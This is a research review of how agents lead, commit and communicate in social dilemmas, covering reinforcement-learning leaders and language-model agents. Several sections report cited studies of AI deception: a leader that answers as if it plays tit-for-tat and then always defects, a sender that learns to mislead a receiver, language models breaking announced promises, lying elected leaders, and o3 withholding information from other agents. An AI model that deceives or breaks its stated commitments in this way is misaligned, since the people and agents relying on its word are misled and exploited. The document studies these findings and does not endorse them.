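A Q-learning leader that tries all four policies finds that, after a defection, cooperating earns 1 and retaliating earns 0, so it learns to forgive. The follower then learns that it can defect safely, and the leader gets 1 point a round instead of 3. Retaliation is valuable only as part of tit-for-tat, but a follower facing tit-for-tat never defects, so the leader never retaliates and never learns the value of the threat.

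Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that this happens at any learning rate and that a basic policy-gradient method fails in the same way. In their experiments, an evolutionary method, which scores whole policies by their total reward, did learn to lead.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the threat to punish defection would be easy to learn, because defecting after a defection earns the leader 1 and cooperating earns 0. The promise to reward cooperation would be hard to learn, because a follower that has settled on cooperation doesn't react to a stray defection, so the leader earns 5 instead of 3 by defecting. A leader that learns from single actions therefore tends to defect more often, and once that changes its policy, the follower's best response is to defect too.

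The remedy is to let the leader experience how the follower finds out about its policy. Every training episode opens with a series of questions, such as what the leader would do after a defection. The leader earns no reward for its answers. The follower works out its best response to them, and then they play the game. If the leader answers that it would retaliate, the two cooperate for the whole game, so the leader can learn that this was a good answer.

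To save more time, Gerstgrasser and Parkes first trained a follower against random leaders until it could respond well to any set of answers. They tested it on twelve two-player games, each repeated for ten rounds. Five questions are enough for these games, one about the opening move and one about each possible outcome of the previous round. The leaders came close to the best possible reward in all twelve games after about 50,000 steps of play, including the follower's training. When the follower instead learned from scratch for each new leader policy, training took at least 500,000 steps, and in most games it hadn't reached the optimum after 2 million. The Good Shepherd, an earlier evolutionary method, reached similar rewards. Its designers reported them after 1.28 billion steps but didn't publish how early it reached them.

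These games include the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, so agents can learn to lead in a true social dilemma. The followers were free to defect and cooperated because doing so earned them more reward. But they knew the leader's whole policy before the game started, and could rely on the leader to follow it.

### A leader that answers falsely

The leader's answers are messages about what it will do, and the follower can trust them only because the same policy answers the questions and plays the game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested removing this safeguard by giving the leader an extra input that indicated whether it was answering questions or playing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader learned to answer as if it played tit-for-tat and then defected in every round. With the payoffs of the running example, this would give the leader 5 points a round and the follower nothing.

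One bit of information was therefore enough to turn a commitment into cheap talk. The follower was easy to exploit because every leader it had trained against had answered truthfully and it could no longer learn. A follower that kept learning would presumably stop believing the answers, since the listeners in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study recovered most of their losses when they could retrain.

Even a leader that keeps its word may take most of the gains. Gerstgrasser and Parkes show this with a two-player version of the video game Space Invaders, in which one player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other. The seller gets 0.1 points for each alien it shoots and the buyer gets 1, so both can profit from a sale. When the seller led, it learned to charge nearly everything a bullet was worth to the buyer. When the buyer led, it learned to refuse any price much above what a bullet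 was worth to the seller. The players could trade only at multiples of 0.25, so these prices should be 0.75 and 0.25. The follower could refuse any deal, but it gained a little by accepting. This is a bargaining problem rather than a social dilemma, because the players disagree only about the price.

### Shaping a follower that is still learning

A leader can also try to influence each step of a follower's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping. The best-known method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Suppose that θ₁ and θ₂ are the policy settings of two agents and V₁ and V₂ are their expected rewards. Instead of improving V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to improve

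V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂),

which is its reward after the other agent has taken one learning step of size η. Gerstgrasser and Parkes see a difference in aims here. Opponent shaping exploits the way others learn, whereas a Stackelberg leader wants a policy that works however much the others learn.

Shaping can't produce cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If the leader cooperates with probability p, a learning step changes the follower's probability of cooperating by −η(1 + p). The follower therefore moves towards defection for any p, and moves faster when the leader is more cooperative, which gives the leader another reason to defect. In repeated play, the leader can make its own cooperation depend on the follower's last move. The follower can then learn to cooperate, so a leader that looks ahead has a reason to keep cooperating conditionally.

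### Choosing in a fixed order

Leadership can also come from the order in which agents choose. In *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give every agent a rank. During training, the agents choose in order of rank within each time step, and each sees the choices of those ranked above it. After training, they all act at once without communicating. Each agent has a copy of a shared network that can generate the policy of any rank, so a follower can calculate what the leader will do. This works because the agents see the same situation and, after training, always take their most probable action.

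Zhang and colleagues tested this method, called STEP, on the following game, among others (the leader's payoff comes first):

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 0, 5 | −10, −5 | −8, 4 |
| **Leader plays B** | −5, −10 | −5, 0 | −15, −5 |
| **Leader plays C** | 5, 0 | −10, −5 | −10, 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play B, which gives the leader −5 and the follower 0. If the leader commits to A, the follower's best reply is A, and they get 0 and 5, which is better for both. As in a social dilemma, reaching the better outcome requires restraint, because a leader that expects the follower to play A would get 5 by switching to C. Under STEP, the leader can't gain by switching, because the follower would calculate that the leader was going to play C and would also play C, leaving the leader with −10.

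The table gives average rewards over 100 trials. MAPPO and MADDPG are standard methods in which agents choose simultaneously.

| Method | Leader's reward | Follower's reward | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | 0.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| MAPPO | 2.72 | −1.29 | 0.72 |
| MADDPG | 3.20 | −7.90 | −2.35 |

With STEP, both agents played A almost every time. The follower gained a lot, but the leader earned less than the corresponding agent did under the other two methods. Those methods never settled on a stable outcome, so their earnings may not reliably indicate what an agent would earn if it refused to lead.

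In a second matrix game, both agents received the same payoff. The best outcome was worth 10 and a safe one 2, and some failures to coordinate brought a penalty. MAPPO always reached the safe outcome when there was any penalty, while STEP found the best outcome 93% of the time even with a penalty of 100. STEP also beat the other methods in a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, where each car had its own goal, and its advantage grew as traffic became denser. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the merging task was a social dilemma.

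The experiments did not include the Prisoner's Dilemma either. The Stackelberg equilibrium of a single round of that game is mutual defection, so a method that reliably finds this equilibrium would teach both agents to defect. STEP also requires the agents to share a network. This is easy to arrange when one designer trains them all, but an agent would be unwise to give a rival an exact copy of its policy.

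### Leaders that announce their moves

In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022), two agents take turns leading. The leader announces its next action and must then play it, while the follower can respond however it likes.

Each outcome of their games yields certain amounts of two goods. Both agents receive the same amounts but value them differently. Agent 1 adds the squares of the two amounts and so prefers a lot of one good, whereas agent 2 multiplies them and prefers a balance. In one game, the four outcomes are worth this much to them (agent 1's value comes first):

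| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays L** | 17, 4 | 3.25, 1.5 |
| **Agent 1 plays M** | 10, 3 | 13, 6 |

Both agents want to choose the same action, but agent 1 prefers L and agent 2 prefers M. This is a coordination problem, not a social dilemma, because neither agent can gain by switching when their actions match.

Röpke and colleagues compared several protocols. In the cooperative ones, an agent uses a single policy whether it leads or follows, and a follower shifts this policy towards its best reply before it acts. An agent that learns to exploit announcements will therefore behave the same way when it leads, and its partner can exploit it in turn. In the self-interested protocol, an agent learns one policy for leading and a separate reply to each announcement. Each version ran 100 times for 5,000 rounds. These are the results for the last tenth of the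 rounds:

| Protocol | Both play L | Both play M |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 5% | 95% |
| Cooperative, leader announces its action | 24% | 76% |
| Cooperative, leader announces its probabilities | 9% | 91% |
| Self-interested, leader announces its action | 17% | 83% |

The agents already matched nearly every time without communication, so announcements mostly changed which match they reached. Agent 1 got its favourite more often, which left agent 2 worse off. Cooperative announcements also made learning moderately faster.

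In some self-interested runs, each agent announced its own favourite when it led, so the pair alternated between L and M. Alternating gives them average amounts of 3.5 and 1.5, worth 14.5 to agent 1 and 5.25 to agent 2, a compromise between the two matches. Röpke and colleagues point out that neither agent can gain by breaking such a cycle. Alternating pairs play L half the time, and L was played in only 17% of rounds, so at most about a third of the runs can have ended this way.

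Self-interested announcements could also do harm. One game had three stable outcomes, one of which was worse for both agents than another. Pairs played this worse outcome 6% of the time without communication and 12% of the time with self-interested announcements. Röpke and colleagues suggest that this is because agents learn one outcome for each leader, which gives them two chances to learn a bad one.

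A binding announcement can also give the follower the advantage. In another game, agent 1 wanted their actions to match and agent 2 wanted them to differ. Their actions differed in about 98% of rounds without communication but only 56% with self-interested announcements, close to the half we would expect if the follower always got the outcome it wanted. Agent 2 could reduce its losses by varying its announcements, which kept its average amounts of the two goods balanced.

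When Röpke and colleagues let leaders choose whether to announce their moves, some pairs learned to use silence. One agent always announced its move and played one equilibrium, while the other never announced its move and played the other equilibrium.

### Learning what to tell a follower

An agent that knows more than its follower can lead without committing to anything. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a sender to influence a receiver that learns from its own rewards and can ignore every message.

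One of their tasks is a learning version of the persuasion problem from the previous section. A professor writes recommendation letters for students, one third of them strong and two thirds weak. An employer gains 1 point for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one and gets 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 point for every student hired. Suppose the professor recommends all the strong students and a fraction x of the weak ones. An employer who follows the recommendations then gains an average of 1/3 point per student in the pool from strong hires and loses 2x/3 from weak ones, so following them is better than ignoring them as long as x is below 1/2.

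The table gives the theoretical rewards per student for the outcome that each training method reached:

| Training method | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either gradient with obedience constraints | almost 2/3 | slightly above 0 |

With either gradient alone, the agents ended up babbling and the employer hired nobody. DIAL, which trains the speaker to serve the listener, produced an honest professor. The professor learned to mix truth and lies to its own advantage only with obedience constraints.

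The constraints enter the sender's training as a penalty. The receiver should do at least as well by acting on the message it got, σ, as by acting as if it had received some other message σ′:

Σ_s d(s) φ(σ | s) Σ_a [π(a | σ) − π(a | σ′)] · W_R(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here d(s) is how often situation s occurs, φ(σ | s) is the probability that the sender then sends σ, π(a | σ) is the probability that the receiver responds with action a, and W_R is the receiver's long-run reward. For an employer that hires only recommended students, this gives 1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 0, the same limit as before.

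A babbling pair also satisfies the condition, because a receiver that ignores messages behaves the same after σ and σ′, which makes the left-hand side 0. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest also requiring the receiver's benefit to exceed a small margin. A babbling pair cannot meet this requirement. Their professor became more honest when they raised this margin or increased the weight of the penalty.

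Lin and colleagues have the sender describe the situation and let the receiver decide what to do with the information. A conventional obedience constraint would have the sender recommend an action, but they found this too brittle for agents that learn by trial and error, because a receiver that gets a few bad recommendations may stop listening altogether.

The signalling gradient adapts DIAL's idea to a self-interested sender. It also passes information back through the receiver's policy, but weights it by W_S, the *sender's* long-run reward. With η for the settings of the sender's network, the update is proportional to the average of

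W_S(s, a) · [∇_η log φ(σ | s) + ∇_η log π(a | σ)].

The first term makes the sender repeat messages that preceded high rewards. The second shows how a different message would change the receiver's action. Lin and colleagues argue that an ordinary policy gradient is biased because it leaves out the second term. Their claim seems wrong when messages are discrete and the receiver is fixed, because the average reward after each message already reflects how the receiver reacts. The extra term may still help by giving the sender more detailed feedback.

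The signalling gradient made little difference in the letter-writing task, but Lin and colleagues found it essential in a harder one, set on a small grid. The sender wanted the receiver to reach a red apple, while the receiver wanted a green one. The sender knew where both apples were, but the receiver could see only its own position. The researchers also report that the sender's deception did not lower the agents' combined reward.

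In both tasks, the follower was free to disobey, and the leader took most of the gain from a successful scheme. Neither task is a social dilemma, because the sender only talks and the receiver alone decides what happens. The sender also needed access to the receiver's network during training. Like the exploited follower in the previous section, the employer would lose little by punishing the leader, so it could refuse to hire anyone until the letters became more honest, but the training didn't encourage this. Lin and colleagues mention the possibility, which arises because their receivers care about future rewards.

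### Leading by behaviour, or with no leader at all

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles et al., 2019) uses behaviour as the signal. Some agents, called innovators, train on their own rewards, while others, called imitators, learn to match how cooperatively the innovators behave. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, an innovator whose partner copies it gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it has a selfish reason to cooperate. In Cleanup, an innovator that goes to the river can expect imitators to follow.

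Worlds like Cleanup are true social dilemmas, and the innovators remain self-interested, but the imitators follow because the designer trains them to. An imitator that cared only about apples would do better to stay in the field while the innovator cleaned, so the obedience constraint does not hold for the followers. The method removes the dilemma for them by giving them a motive to reciprocate. Every agent can gain from the resulting cooperation.

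Danassis and co-authors study agents without a leader in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021). The agents share a fishery, and each learns from its own experience. They all see the same arbitrary signal, such as a number that repeats in a fixed cycle. The signal contains no information about the fish, but agents can learn to fish at some points in the cycle and hold back at others.

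Chicken shows why such a signal can help self-interested agents. With the payoffs from the opening section (T = 4, R = 3, P = 0, S = 1), two players who can't coordinate may each cooperate at random half the time, which earns them an average of 2 points a round. If both can see whether the day is odd or even, one can defect on odd days and the other on even days, so each averages 2.5. Neither gains by breaking this pattern, because a player who defects on the wrong day gets 0 instead of 1. The same signal wouldn't help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the day.

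## What happens when the agents use ordinary language?

The agents in the earlier experiments either invented a code or used one that a designer gave them. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text from large amounts of human writing, already share a language. Two of them can talk before their first move in a Prisoner's Dilemma without having to learn what "I will cooperate" means. Their training text also includes many examples of people keeping and breaking promises, and following or resenting their leaders, so they may behave more like people than like a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing.

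### What talk does for people

People cooperate more in one-shot dilemmas when they can talk first. In theory, talking should have no effect, because it doesn't change the payoffs and defecting always gives a higher one. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in one-shot games, and by about 40 points in repeated games where people could talk before every round.

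*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 comparisons to measure the effect of communication on cooperation. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in a group that talked cooperated more than about 84% of people in groups that didn't. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). Language models exchange text, so the lower figure is the better comparison for them.

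Promises seem to explain much of why discussion increases cooperation. In *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (1988), Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes found that groups cooperated far more when every member had promised to. If even one member had not promised, a person's promise didn't predict whether that person would cooperate.

People might keep promises to avoid disappointing someone, or because they feel bound by their own word. Vanberg (2008) separated these motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* Pairs exchanged messages before one of them decided whether to help the other at a personal loss. Vanberg then gave some deciders a new partner and showed them whether someone else had promised to help that partner. The new partner expected help as much as the original one did, but deciders were less willing to keep another person's promise than their own. This suggests that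 people keep promises partly because they made them.

### Leading by example and leading by words

Studies of human leadership mostly use public goods games in which one member contributes first and the others see how much. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that groups with such a leader contributed more than groups without one, and more still when the leader could exclude members. Whether one person led throughout or the members took turns made no significant difference. When groups decided for themselves whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, although groups with leaders earned much more.

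In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007), leading by example raised contributions when, as in Hermalin's model, only the leader knew how much a contribution was worth. When everybody knew, it had no effect on the total. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether leading by example works when it conveys no information about the payoffs.

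A leader can also announce a contribution without committing to it. Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues (2011) compared announcements with binding commitments in *Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation in social dilemma situations*. Both raised contributions by similar amounts. Leaders announced more than they were willing to commit to, and followers who heard only an announcement tended to contribute more as a result. A human leader's words can therefore work about as well as an example, at least for a while.

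### One word in a Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language model agents play a Stag Hunt with a channel that carried one word per round. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing and hare hunters got 3. An agent can therefore expect to score more by hunting stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will too. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 67% likely to hunt stag.

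The agents were four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send one word. Most of the words in cooperative rounds were "stag". Groups made up of two pairs of related models already cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages, and always cooperated with them.

This effect is very large, but it comes from a Stag Hunt, where reassurance is enough for players to cooperate, and from models that had already learned what "stag" meant.

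### Talk compared with practice

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a curriculum of practice games that built up to a harder final game, a ten-round public goods game for four players. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, so a contributed token returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Players could then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took 3 from the target.

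The curriculum did not change the models' weights. Instead, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the record of each practice game and wrote a short strategic lesson, which the agents then saw in their prompts. These are the average payoffs in the final game:

| Preparation | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One similar practice game | 199.0 |
| Three practice games in random order | 182.0 |
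| Three practice games from simple to complex | 153.6 |
| The same games, with bland lessons such as "consider your options carefully" | 251.1 |

The full curriculum reduced payoffs by 27.4%, and the last row shows that the lessons caused the drop. The practice games included three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with an end known to the agents. Claude reasonably concluded that players should defect from the start of such games, and the agents applied that advice in a longer game where cooperation had a better chance.

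Madmoun and Lahlou present this as a contrast between talk that works and training that backfires. But they measured the success of talk in the Stag Hunt and the failure of the curriculum in a public goods game. When they added one-word messages to the public goods game, talk did about as much damage as the curriculum:

| Growth of the pot | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
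|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | no | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With a growth factor of 1.6, messages increased contributions by about half but cut payoffs by 31%. At these contribution levels, each player should have earned about 258 tokens over ten rounds without messages and 285 with them. Punishment must therefore have destroyed about 74 tokens per player in the groups without messages and 158 in the groups with them. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The agents may also have punished more harshly when someone broke a promise, though the payoffs alone can't show this.

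The success at a factor of 4.0 is little evidence about dilemmas. With four players, each contributed token then returns exactly 1 to the contributor and 1 to each of the others, so players lose nothing by contributing. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rules. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 80 a round, or 800 over ten rounds, not 480. Either those games were shorter or the agents kept punishing one another despite full contributions.

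Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them. They did this only at the factor of 4.0, so the result doesn't show that messages lead those models to cooperate in a social dilemma.

### Messages in 19,200 repeated games

In September 2026, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reported a direct test on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs of models played 19,200 games of ten rounds each, without being told how many rounds there would be. In half of the games, each agent wrote one non-binding sentence before every round, and both saw the sentences before they acted. The study also used Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) and Harmony, in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Each of the four games appeared in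 six versions, such as a business deal or an interaction between friends.

Lorè and colleagues mainly wanted to know how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Across all the games, messages cut this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, since an agent that always defects never switches, but cooperation rose as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had the same payoffs as the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the share of cooperative actions rose from 58.6% to 82.1%. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 42.2% to 72.3%, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74.

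The four models differed a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Cooperation, no messages | Cooperation, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% | 43.7% | 90.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 79.8% |

An agent that tossed a coin each round would switch 50% of the time. Qwen and Granite switched far more often because, without messages, most of their agents alternated between the two actions. This doesn't look like strategy, since Qwen also switched 99.8% of the time in Harmony, where it could have earned more by always cooperating. Lorè and colleagues mention that the models may tend to avoid repeating their last answer, but they did not test this.

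Most of the average gain in cooperation comes from these two models. An agent that alternates between actions cooperates half the time, so anything that made it settle on cooperating would look like a large effect of communication. Gemma and Falcon, which had no strong habit of alternating, gained only 10.5 and 9.3 points. Those smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much the messages helped with the dilemma itself.

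To see whether the content of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed the text that an agent saw just before acting. This is an intervention test of the kind Lowe and colleagues recommend. One replacement was a list of irrelevant facts ("The sky is blue. Grass is green."). The table shows the change in the expected rate of switching compared with no text at all, in percentage points:

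| Text before the action | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | −12.9 | −4.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Irrelevant facts | −7.4 | −4.8 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| The same facts, labelled as the partner's message | +8.2 | +0.5 | +6.4 | +10.9 |

Irrelevant facts steadied Falcon as much as a real message did. Only Qwen became clearly steadier after a real message than after either kind of irrelevant text. Granite's switching fell by more than 70 points in the full games, even though its partner's latest message had almost no immediate effect. Lorè and colleagues suggest that earlier messages may have had a cumulative effect, or that writing a message may have anchored an agent to its own stated plan. The second possibility resembles people feeling bound by their promises, but these tests measured switching, not whether an agent kept its word.

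The models' responses to a message depended on what had happened before. A selfish message made Gemma's next actions less stable than a friendly one did if the partner had just cooperated, but more stable if the partner had just defected. This pattern wouldn't appear if the models ignored messages or took every one at face value.

All four models are small by current standards, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. Lorè and colleagues say the results may not hold for larger models or for models trained to reason at length before answering. Even among these four models, messages made agents less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. All five were framed as a social or team interaction.

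### Announced promises that models break

Larger models look much less reliable in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), which tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of Qwen3. The models played six one-shot games with three to five players. Each prompt explained the rules, told the model what it and the others had publicly announced, and asked what it would really do. On average, the models broke their announced promise in 56.6% of scenarios.

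Some broken promises do no harm. If two people have offered to volunteer and only one is needed, the other can withdraw. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the deviations into four classes, assuming that everyone else does what they announced:

| Class | Agent's own payoff | Group's outcome | Example | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | no worse | withdrawing an offer to volunteer when somebody else has offered too | 72.9% |
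| Selfish | rises | worse | announcing a contribution and then keeping the tokens | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | better | ordering a cheaper meal than announced when the group splits the bill | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | no better | withdrawing the only offer to volunteer | 19.3% |

The overall rate mixes all four, so it exaggerates how often models cheat. In the volunteering game, for instance, every profitable deviation is a win-win. The public goods game and the restaurant bill game are much closer to the dilemmas in this report, because every profitable deviation in them hurts the group.

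In the three-player public goods game, each player has 5 tokens, and the pot is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If everyone announces 5 tokens and keeps their word, each gets 7.5. If one player instead keeps all its tokens, it gets 10 and the others get 5 each. The scenarios are divided evenly among the six possible announcements, from 0 to 5 tokens, so a player that breaks every promise to contribute deviates in five sixths of them (83%).

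GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen3 model did exactly that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B broke about half of their promises to contribute, and the smaller Qwen3 model broke none. Across all nine models, the share of these promises that were broken was about two thirds, so the headline figure understates the problem in this game.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations and score how aware the models seemed of breaking a promise. For most of the 20,428 broken promises, the explanation mentioned the announcement little or not at all. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection, rather than planning to deceive.

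A simpler reason why a model might not mention its promise is that it never made one. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same scenarios. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. Vanberg's experiment suggests that people are different, since his subjects felt less bound by a promise that somebody else had made. The prompts also told the models to maximise their final payout. In a one-shot public goods game, this means contributing nothing, so a model that broke its promise was following instructions.

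### Can messages help if models break their promises?

These results need not conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. Lorè and colleagues compared games with and without messages. Shi and colleagues compared an agent's action with its announcement, and all their games included announcements. A model that would never have contributed anything will break every promise to contribute that it is given, but this doesn't show whether other agents' announcements made it more or less generous.

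The games also differed in length. In theory, messages can help in repeated play, where later rounds allow retaliation, but not in a one-shot dilemma. GPT-5's behaviour in the one-shot games fits that prediction better than people's does.

Who wrote the message may also matter. In the repeated games, each agent's own message stayed in the conversation it read before acting. A language model tends to continue a text consistently, so it could be more likely to carry out a plan it wrote itself than one that a prompt attributes to it. Researchers could test this by having the same models play the same one-shot game with no message, with an assigned promise, and with a promise they write themselves.

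The public goods results of Madmoun and Lahlou fall in between. Their agents wrote their own messages, had strict instructions to maximise their own scores, and played for ten rounds. Talking increased their contributions but lowered their scores, so it would have looked like a success if only cooperation had been measured.

### Groups that elect a leader

Research on leaders among language models grew out of GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish, decide privately how much to take, and then discuss the results in ordinary language, without a leader. Only the most powerful models of the time could sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Piatti and colleagues found that communication was critical to the groups that succeeded.

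Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders and elections. In the main version, eight agents share a resource for up to six cycles. Each cycle works like this:

1. Every candidate for leader writes a policy for managing the resource.
2. The voters read the policies and choose one. The candidate with the most votes wins.
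3. All agents privately decide how much to harvest. The winning policy guides them but doesn't bind them.
4. The leader alone sees what everybody took and reports on it, truthfully or not.
5. The agents discuss the results and reflect on what to do next.

The resource then grows back by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to its maximum. If it falls below 5 units, the game ends.

Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared groups without a leader, groups with one appointed leader, and groups that held an election among four candidates every cycle. Each leader or candidate had one of four characters. An altruist puts the group's reward above its own, and a prosocial leader weighs the two more evenly. An individualist focuses mostly on its own reward, and a competitive leader tries to do better than the others. The ordinary agents had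 neutral instructions.

Overall, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with appointed leaders and lasted 35.5% longer. These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompts encouraged honesty:

| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) | Groups that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
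| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Appointed, individualist | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Appointed, altruist | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |

Groups did best under a prosocial leader who was appointed rather than elected. Elected leaders did better than appointed ones on average, but the appointed average (167) includes the competitive leader, whose groups collapsed almost at once. Without that leader, the appointed average would be 189, higher than the elected one. Elections therefore seem to protect a group from a terrible leader rather than find it the best one, and Faulkner and colleagues make a similar point.

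When candidates of all four character types ran, the prosocial and altruistic ones won most of the votes, and the competitive ones often got none. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, since individualists did well in some of its elections when the prompts allowed deception.

Candidates who lost an election stayed in the group, though. With all four characters present, competitive candidates took 11.5 units per cycle on average, compared with 4.7 for both prosocial and altruistic ones. The others' restraint preserved the resource that the competitive candidates exploited. The comparison with appointed leaders is also unfair, because a group with an appointed prosocial leader contained no competitive agents. To isolate the effect of voting, Faulkner and colleagues would have to keep the same eight agents and pick the leader at random.

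The groups with appointed leaders give clearer evidence that the agents followed. These groups differed only in the leader's character, yet 90% survived under a prosocial leader and none under a competitive one. Under the prosocial leader, the other agents took about 4.7 units each per cycle, almost the same as the leader's 4.9. Without a leader, agents took nearly 8. The followers could have taken more at any time without being fined.

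Part of the reason may be that following was in the agents' interest. Faulkner and colleagues try to prove that their game is a sequential social dilemma, but in their argument an agent that overharvests soon destroys the resource and ends up with less than lasting cooperation would have given it. In the opening section's terms, this is fear without greed, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. A leader who names a sustainable harvest then helps agents reach an outcome they would want to maintain. Overharvesting becomes tempting again near the end of a six-cycle game, because few future harvests remain to protect.

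When the prompts allowed lying, the average harvest of GPT-4o groups with elected leaders fell only from 179 to 168. It fell more, from 171 to 122, in groups whose candidates included two individualists, a competitor and only one prosocial agent. Rival candidates can expose a leader's false report, but this may help only if some of them care about the group.

Leaders mattered even more in larger groups. With 20 GPT-4.1 agents and no leader, every group exhausted the resource in the first cycle, while 90% of the groups with elected leaders survived. However, kind leaders did not do better in every simulation. In a 2025 study that Faulkner and colleagues cite, based on the game Port of Mars, less altruistic characters kept a colony alive more effectively, perhaps because they were better at pressuring others to contribute.

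### Habits that the models bring with them

Some models cooperate without any messages. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds without communicating. The agents could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another, or one that had no sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, about as much as people did in the experiment on which the game was based. OpenAI's o1-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers, contributed 5.4. Communication could therefore raise Llama's contributions only slightly, but it would have to raise o1-mini's a great deal to reach the same level.

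A model can also fail to communicate when communicating has no downside. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten agents needed information from one another to finish their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the prompts told them to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

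Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, but it reached only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. It could do the work, but it withheld information. Giving agents a small bonus for sharing helped the models that held back. The task is not a social dilemma, so these results show that language models can communicate badly even without a conflict of interest.

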